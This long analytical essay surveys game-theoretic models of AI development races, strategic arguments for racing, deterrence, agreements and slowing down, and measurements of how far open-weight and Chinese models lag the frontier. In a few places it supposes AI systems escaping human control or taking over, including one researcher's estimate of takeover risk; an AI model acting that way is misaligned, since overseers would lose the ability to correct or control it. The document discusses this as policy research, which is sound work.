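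When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, so the winner is likely to be reckless only if every team is weak. When they know every team's capabilities, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind. Publishing capabilities can therefore make a race safer when enmity is low, as in the second row, and more dangerous when enmity is high and teams differ widely in skill.

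The answer also changes if luck can affect who wins. In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker performer win sometimes. How much performance matters is called the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*. A state that performs better by 0.1 wins with a probability of 52% if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, as in the original model.

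A race that depends more on luck is generally less dangerous, because a state gains less from cutting corners. Luck also strengthens the case for public information. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous if *m* is above about 6 and safer if it is below that. The paper concludes that disclosure helps early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and can be dangerous near the end, when a little more effort may settle the outcome.

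It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede, decisiveness is difficult to quantify. Their historical examples illustrate the model more than they test it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and made the United States hurry, whereas South Africa's secret nuclear programme did not provoke its rivals into a race. Governments act on how decisive they believe the race to be. On this view, exaggerated claims that AGI is close and that more spending will surely produce it could make a race more dangerous.

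The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems wrong for AI, since several developers train and test powerful models at the same time. If the loser's carelessness matters too, each side receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If enmity is 1 and neither side knows its own capability, safety falls by half when the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's, unless both sides had chosen complete safety in the original model.

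### When a lead is dangerous

In the 2013 model, a longer lead is never worse for safety when capabilities are known. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses more realistic timing and reaches a less reassuring result. It models two states that learn about a technology over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

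If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, that state waits to deploy its technology until it has caught up. The race is then most dangerous when the two states are level. But if enmity is high and the lagging state's technology gives it a real chance of winning, it deploys early. This is especially risky because it does not fully understand the technology, and the leader may respond by taking more risks itself. Such a race becomes safer if the lagging state catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a version it understands.

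This complicates the case for using a lead to buy time for safety. A policy that holds a hostile rival slightly behind might leave it in the most dangerous position, able to gamble but not to compete carefully. In the model, holding it much further behind or letting it draw level would be safer. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result as general advice about widening or narrowing gaps. They are more confident about reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model and often reduces it.

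Their second result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states can hold back their strongest version if it carries a risk of disaster above about 20% each time a state deploys it. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because the states would start using a version they had considered too dangerous. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk again. Safety research is less likely to have this perverse effect between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying everything they have.

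Where the model has several equilibria, these results come from the least dangerous one, so they describe states that coordinate fairly well. Another assumption is that the technology is perfectly safe once a state has fully mastered it, but the results are largely similar when this assumption is relaxed.

Stafford and colleagues find that competition can also reduce caution when an accident harms only the state responsible. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race of this kind from earlier work by Domingos and Han. An unsafe move gives a company 1.5 units of progress and a safe one gives 1 unit at an extra cost, so the unsafe move is better in any single round. The risk comes only at the end of the race, when the winner may suffer a setback that is more likely the more unsafe moves it has made.

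One way to avoid a dangerous race is to compensate the laggard for staying out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the bargain works, it needs no outside enforcer. But when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard lies within a certain range.

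### Whether to race at all

All these models are about how recklessly competitors will race. A simpler game can show when they would both prefer to hold back. Two states each choose between restraint and racing. The game is symmetric, so the numbers below give only one state's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

If a state expects its rival to show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that sees a 50% chance of its rival racing will still race.

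If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Each state then races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma, and the first version a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough to end the race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing still has the higher payoff. The states would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on a penalty worth more than 1 for racing alone.

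The payoff for racing alone depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Suppose they value sole possession of it at 6 and a disaster at 0. If they think a state racing alone has an even chance of causing a disaster, the payoff is 3. If they put the chance at one in six, the payoff is 5, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma although the technology has not changed. The same happens if they still expect an even chance of disaster but value sole possession at 10. A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage is therefore playing a different game from one that does not, and two governments may each misjudge which game the other is playing.

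Researchers disagree about which version fits the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Young consider the race a trust dilemma because racing makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. The 2026 paper drops the assumption that the two states are alike. A frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

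### Races that go on

In a one-shot game, neither side has time to see what the other is doing and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses in a contest between two firms that has no finish line. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

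The outcome depends on this risk, which the paper summarises as an effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. There are then three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a permanent agreement to go slowly, because each earns more by racing.
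- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of development) are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. Firms that start level at the edge of safety each get about 0.40 if both pace for ever and 0.34 if both race. But a leading firm that slows down against a rival that always races does slightly worse than if it had raced from the start. This is the trust dilemma again, but here whether it arises depends on the level of danger. If safety knowledge improved at 0.9 of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing would become possible at a much lower level of danger.

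In the first region, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the firms prefer racing to pacing even if both could be trusted to slow down. People outside the firms may well regret the race, because the model includes only lost profits and none of the other harm a disaster would do.

Secrecy undermines pacing here, because a firm that can hide a new model until deployment can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short. The older finding that information can be harmful concerns a single contest, where learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. In a continuing contest, the same knowledge also lets a team punish a rival that breaks an understanding between them. The case for disclosing internal capabilities is therefore much stronger if developers have such an understanding.

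*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how fast laboratories would develop AI if they competed and if they followed a common speed rule. The race in the model starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that speeds up gets its profits sooner and is more likely to become the market leader, but it bears only part of the danger it creates.

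With *N* laboratories, each will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of leadership, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader as a prize. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If all the laboratories follow a common rule, none gains a head start and together they take the whole danger into account, so the threshold falls to *r*, or 0.25% a month.

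| Arrangement in Gan's main scenario | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 28 | 53% |
| Three race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five race | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow down somewhat too, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If all three must instead devote 25% of their computing to safety, up from 5%, they put more of the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%.

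None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4%, but there is much less to gain. The rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing. It looks so attractive partly because the model leaves out the loss to customers or patients who would wait longer for better AI.

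Gan's result on openness matters most for the dispute over diffusion. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a lead of zero results in no safety at all. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still win by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's ideal case everyone immediately shares any gain from doing so.

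Real open-weight releases look more like the older model. They help followers catch up with an earlier frontier, but the developer keeps its newest work private and can still profit from being first. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring back part of the race, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. His theorem therefore gives little support for publishing weights to slow a race.

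### What the models leave out

All this work assumes a trade-off between safety and speed. The assumption is reasonable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that a firm that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to less careful competitors. But the trade-off does not always produce a race to the bottom. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not all neglect safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize companies for their failures. In the models, this would mean an extra penalty for a careless winner, which could change the result as much as a longer lead would.

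Misuse is a more serious omission for the question of diffusion. The models give a probability that a developer's own project goes wrong, and the game ends when somebody wins or a disaster happens. They leave out criminals who download an AI model and defenders who use one to repair software. Releasing an AI model could reduce the pressure to race but increase the danger from misuse, and the release would still appear to be an improvement in a formal model that includes only developers.

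These models also make favorable assumptions about the winner. A successful project is worth 1 to the team that completes it, and the models count harm to everyone else only as the enmity of its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, merging all the teams therefore looks ideal, because the remaining team would have no competitors and would choose complete safety. But that team would be the kind of single controller that Davidson and colleagues warn against. The model can support the claim that fewer competitors would take more care, but it cannot show that the world would be safer with them in control.

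Another difficulty is that the race may involve both firms and states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. Gan models competing laboratories but not foreign rivals. If a government slowed its own laboratories with a common rule, the domestic race would be safer, but the country's lead over another might shrink, which could make the international race more dangerous.

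Finally, most of the models have a finish line, where one competitor wins the prize and can no longer be overtaken. There may be no such point if followers can keep catching up. Fudenberg and Koh show that removing the finish line does not by itself remove the incentive to race, because a temporary lead can still be profitable. Without a finish line, though, competitors can reward each other's restraint later, as long as they survive and can see what the others are doing.

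## Race, deter, agree or slow down: the strategic arguments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

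The case for racing holds only if whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage, a rival is also trying to build it, and the leader can stay ahead. The leader must also keep control of its AI and be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Critics dispute all of these premises, mostly with arguments that don't require states to be altruistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against even the likely winner's national interest. They define racing as a state making its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

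### Whether the first to arrive would dominate

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would let one state fully dominate its rivals only if it brought a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state fully dominates a rival that can still destroy its cities.

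Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the jump will be large enough. They imagine a scale of AI capability on which level 30 might overwhelm level 15 but not level 29. In that case, being first to reach a particular level would not be decisive unless the gap were large enough. Better AI may also be slow to increase military strength, because drones and other weapons still have to be manufactured in large numbers.

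The usual reply is that AI will speed up AI research, causing an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of models helps build the next one faster. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made what used to be 30 months of progress. But if the rival's research then speeds up just as much, the leader is still only three months ahead on the calendar, and has about that long to make its superiority permanent, presumably by disarming or coercing a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that humans are especially likely to lose control of AI during an intelligence explosion, in which case no state would have the advantage.

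A defender of racing can accept much of this and still want a lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes a continuing contest with no finish line, over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest, whose systems the rest of the world uses and which countries stay politically stable. In such a contest, even a temporary lead is worth having. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

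This is more plausible than Aschenbrenner's argument, but it justifies less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not even call it racing to AGI, because the losers could catch up later. Such an advantage may be a good reason for export controls and heavy investment, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a serious risk of war or of losing control of AI.

### Whether a lead can last

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, prevented Chinese firms from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and deterred distillation. The argument rests mainly on chips. A developer with more of them can run more experiments and discover better algorithms, which then make its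 chips go further. The company expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. (It would also profit from weaker Chinese competition.)

Other forces shorten a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also distil the leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level would stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. If a rival has copied the leader's unpublished weights, a comparison of the two countries' public models may show a lead that no longer exists.

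Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would not stop a country from stealing model weights. But the country would still need chips to use them. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run fewer copies of the stolen model and would find it harder to train a successor. Theft would therefore reduce a lead based on chips but probably not eliminate it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country may also lose a race it starts. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Defenders of racing can answer that a government may change its intentions within months, while data centres and chip factories take years to build. A country that waits for proof that a rival is racing could therefore respond too late. But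 this is a reason to maintain the capacity to race, which a country can do without neglecting safety now.

### War before anyone wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that the better a leader protects its project, the more reason its rival has to attack it. A rival that can steal the leader's models may keep pace without fighting, but one that cannot, and that believes superintelligence would negate its nuclear deterrent, faces a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited.

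They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. First, the rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would lose its main reason to race. Second, the leader might hide its project, but the construction and electricity involved make this unlikely to work. Third, the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then it must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

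The argument depends on governments being well informed and acting on what they know. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, give reasons to doubt that a government would launch a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader attacking a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might quickly convince sceptics.

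Racing could also cause a war that nobody planned. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may overestimate its chances of winning. Automated weapons and decision systems would leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in the already dangerous dispute over the island. These risks seem more credible than a carefully reasoned first strike because they do not require either government to understand superintelligence.

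### Whether the winner keeps control

The race assumes that AI could defeat every army in the world. If so, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be more likely. One system could get that far ahead of all others only through extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to check whether older methods of control still worked. Winning the race would also make a coup at home more likely, a danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

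Supporters of rapid development reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models may eventually do much of the safety research. On this view, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if progress is twice as fast, each generation of models is available for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers have less time to learn from each one. Racing also makes their findings less useful, since a test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

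Even if AI were perfectly obedient, leaders could misuse it, and competition might push people to hand over more and more decisions to it until they no longer governed themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that societies need laws, treaties and public debate to deal with these problems. Better models can help a little with these, but they do not speed up parliamentary deliberation as much as they speed up laboratory research.

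A state might still decide to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. The first row of the table shows this case, with loss of control counted as a loss of 100, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

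| Assumption | Expected loss from building | Expected loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's figures | 10 | 20 |
| Chinese dominance is half as bad as loss of control | 10 | 11 |
| Haste raises the American risk to 25% | 25 | 20 |
| An agreement lowers the chance of China building to 5% | 10 | 5 |

The second row assumes that China, if it builds, also has a 10% chance of losing control. The decision can change without anyone becoming less selfish. It depends heavily on how likely the rival is to build. If that chance were 80%, building would be the better choice in each of the first three rows. Anthropic would add that a Chinese project might be less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

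Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and threats or agreements can lower the chance further. This is reasonable, but it means their argument will not persuade an official who already believes China is certain to race.

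### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. They propose that states that do not trust each other could stop such a race through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, using covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If every government expected this response, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence first.

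Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the idea because it could buy time for safety research and negotiation. But states would protect their valuable AI projects well, perhaps using AI to repair software flaws as fast as attackers found them. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might attack because it wrongly suspected that a data centre was training a forbidden system.

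Deterrence also requires both sides to know roughly where the threshold for retaliation is. Nobody can say which training run would bring a developer too close to superintelligence, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. The threshold would also move as the computing power needed for a given capability fell, until a project no longer required a huge, visible data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at most, and they remain undecided about whether to pursue deterrence.

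If governments would attack a nuclear power's data centres, the threat behind MAIM is credible, but racing could start a war. If they would not, racing is less likely to provoke an attack, but the threat is not credible. Anyone who dismisses the danger of preventive war therefore has little reason to trust deterrence, unless sabotage short of war would be enough.

### Agreement between rivals

Katzke and Futerman regard the contest as a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and adjusting the payoffs. They lower the value of mutual racing because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone because dominance is doubtful. Racing is then as good as restraint if the other state holds back and better if the other state races, so a cautious government would still race.

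The answer changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers further. With their final numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn against reading much into the numbers themselves, but in their model, the dangers of racing and doubts about the prize make restraint the better choice only if states also have a form of cooperation that works.

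Verification is the main difficulty. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. It works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. They accept that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but argue that a superintelligence project would, because satellites could see its enormous data centres and states could keep their military computing elsewhere.

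Verification is probably the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. Companies already train increasingly capable general models in enormous data centres for commercial reasons, so an inspector could count the chips but might not be able to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. They reply that verification need not be perfect, because each side needs less certainty the more both prefer restraint.

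Supporters of a lead often see it as the way to reach an agreement. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A large lead gives the leader more to offer and more to threaten with. But the trailing country may refuse a deal that keeps it behind permanently, unless it gets something valuable in return, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager model.

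Sharing safety research requires less trust. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal, and the same should be true of superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because safety research can also make AI more useful to an army, while permissive action links do not make a bomb more powerful.

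### How large a lead would be enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development through outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that did not slow down would overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter from the same year, also supported slowing down.

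Aschenbrenner similarly wrote of "cashing in" part of a lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so. In their view, the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models sooner and governments less willing to regulate them. That is plausible, and close competition can be dangerous in most of the formal models. But a longer lead only gives the leader a chance to be careful, and the leader may prefer to extend its lead.

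Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down. Nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. She infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and attributes this more to anxiety about China than to the measured gap between models. When Chinese models trail on benchmarks, people point to China's engineers, data or electricity instead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does not make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If every Chinese strength counts as catching up, no lead will feel large enough, and people can always argue that the United States must get further ahead before it slows down.

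A lead can still be useful despite Qian's objection, but its supporters need to say when they would start using it. If the rival continues at full speed, a country with a 12-month lead can stop for 12 months, work at half speed for 24 or work at three-quarters speed for 48 before the rival catches up. It can do only one of these, once, unless it can rebuild the lead. A 24-month lead doubles each figure.

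Whether Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months is enough depends on what the time is needed for. Twelve months could be enough to test a new model extensively and make many software repairs, but not to build defences against a new virus if, as Amodei expects, these take several years. Nobody knows how long a lead would be needed to learn to control superintelligence. One AI safety researcher guesses that a developer with a three-month lead would still face about a 20% chance of AI takeover, and that two or three years well spent on safety would reduce the risk substantially. That guess suggests that Anthropic's target lead could help but still be too short.

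A country with ten times its rival's computing power could also match the rival's work on capability with a tenth of its own computing power and devote the other 90% to safety. This is the most attractive use of a lead in chips, because the country would not have to fall behind. But it may gain less time than it seems to, because once AI systems do most of the research, even a tenth of the leader's chips might produce very fast progress. In the United States, the strategy would also require the leading companies, which are racing one another, to slow down together.

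Many safety measures would barely reduce America's lead over China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers rules requiring large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic misuse. He supposes the tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a model such as GPT-6. After asking people at AI companies about staff, complexity and delay, he estimates the full cost of the rules at about 1% of the cost of training. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%. Together, these measures would reduce a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 to one.

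Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a 2% increase in costs would shorten it by only three to six days. He cites a calculation that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage to about two to one. Starting from ten to one, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months on the same scale. He therefore finds it strange that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of China also support these sales.

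These are rough estimates, and a percentage of training costs may not measure the effect of delay well. If a test held up every release by three months, the public would get each model three months later, but the developer could keep training the next one. Alexander's figures also do not apply to a real slowdown, which would shrink the lead month by month. But governments that want only disclosure and testing can require them now, without first agreeing on how large a lead over China is enough.

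## Measurements of how fast frontier capability spreads

People who want the United States to use its lead for safety need to know how long that lead is. Researchers usually take a follower's best model, find when a leading model first performed as well, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on which models they compare, which tests they use and how they treat small differences in score.

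### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used this index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model released by then and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

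"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag grows to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. This puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But its margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released three days later. (The comparison is less vague than this suggests, because the errors tend to move all the scores together.)

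Measuring the gap in points gives a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain roughly 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same index therefore supports an estimate of four, six or seven months.

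The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, and release-day figures show followers at their closest. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured lags on the day each open model's weights became public, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, when it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

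### Government tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, matched American models that were about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind.

CAISI estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from all the results together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of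 the time.

DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 95% on every mathematics test. But DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in other languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. However, it weights five fields equally, which is only one way to define overall ability.

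*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only cyber abilities, using 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was only four months behind. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

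AISI concluded that the leading open models were 4–7 months behind the frontier on cyber, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of four months on cyber and six months across all fields. The similar cyber results are more credible because the two institutes used largely different tests.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from July, gives little support to Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3, at least on offensive cyber work:

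| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a completed attack shows only that a model can break into small, badly protected systems. The institutes called these results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

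In April, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. Epoch uses different tests from AISI's, so this does not prove that the gap widened again, but there is little sign that it kept narrowing.

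### Why the figures disagree

Some of the figures compare open models with closed ones, and others compare China with the United States. The results are often similar because the best Chinese models have recently been open and the best American ones closed, but they can differ. In December 2026, Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, open models would have been about three months further behind, but China could still have built the same models. If Anthropic had published the weights of its best model, open models would have caught up with the frontier, but China would still have been three months behind until its developers made use of those weights.

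Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the American lead over China at 2.7%. This is a difference in preference scores, which come from people who compare two models' answers and pick the better one. If the leading model scores 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and on the usual scale people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing people's choices. Converting the percentage into months would require knowing how fast the scores rise.

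Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. A four-month lag would then really be seven or eight months, close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of it.

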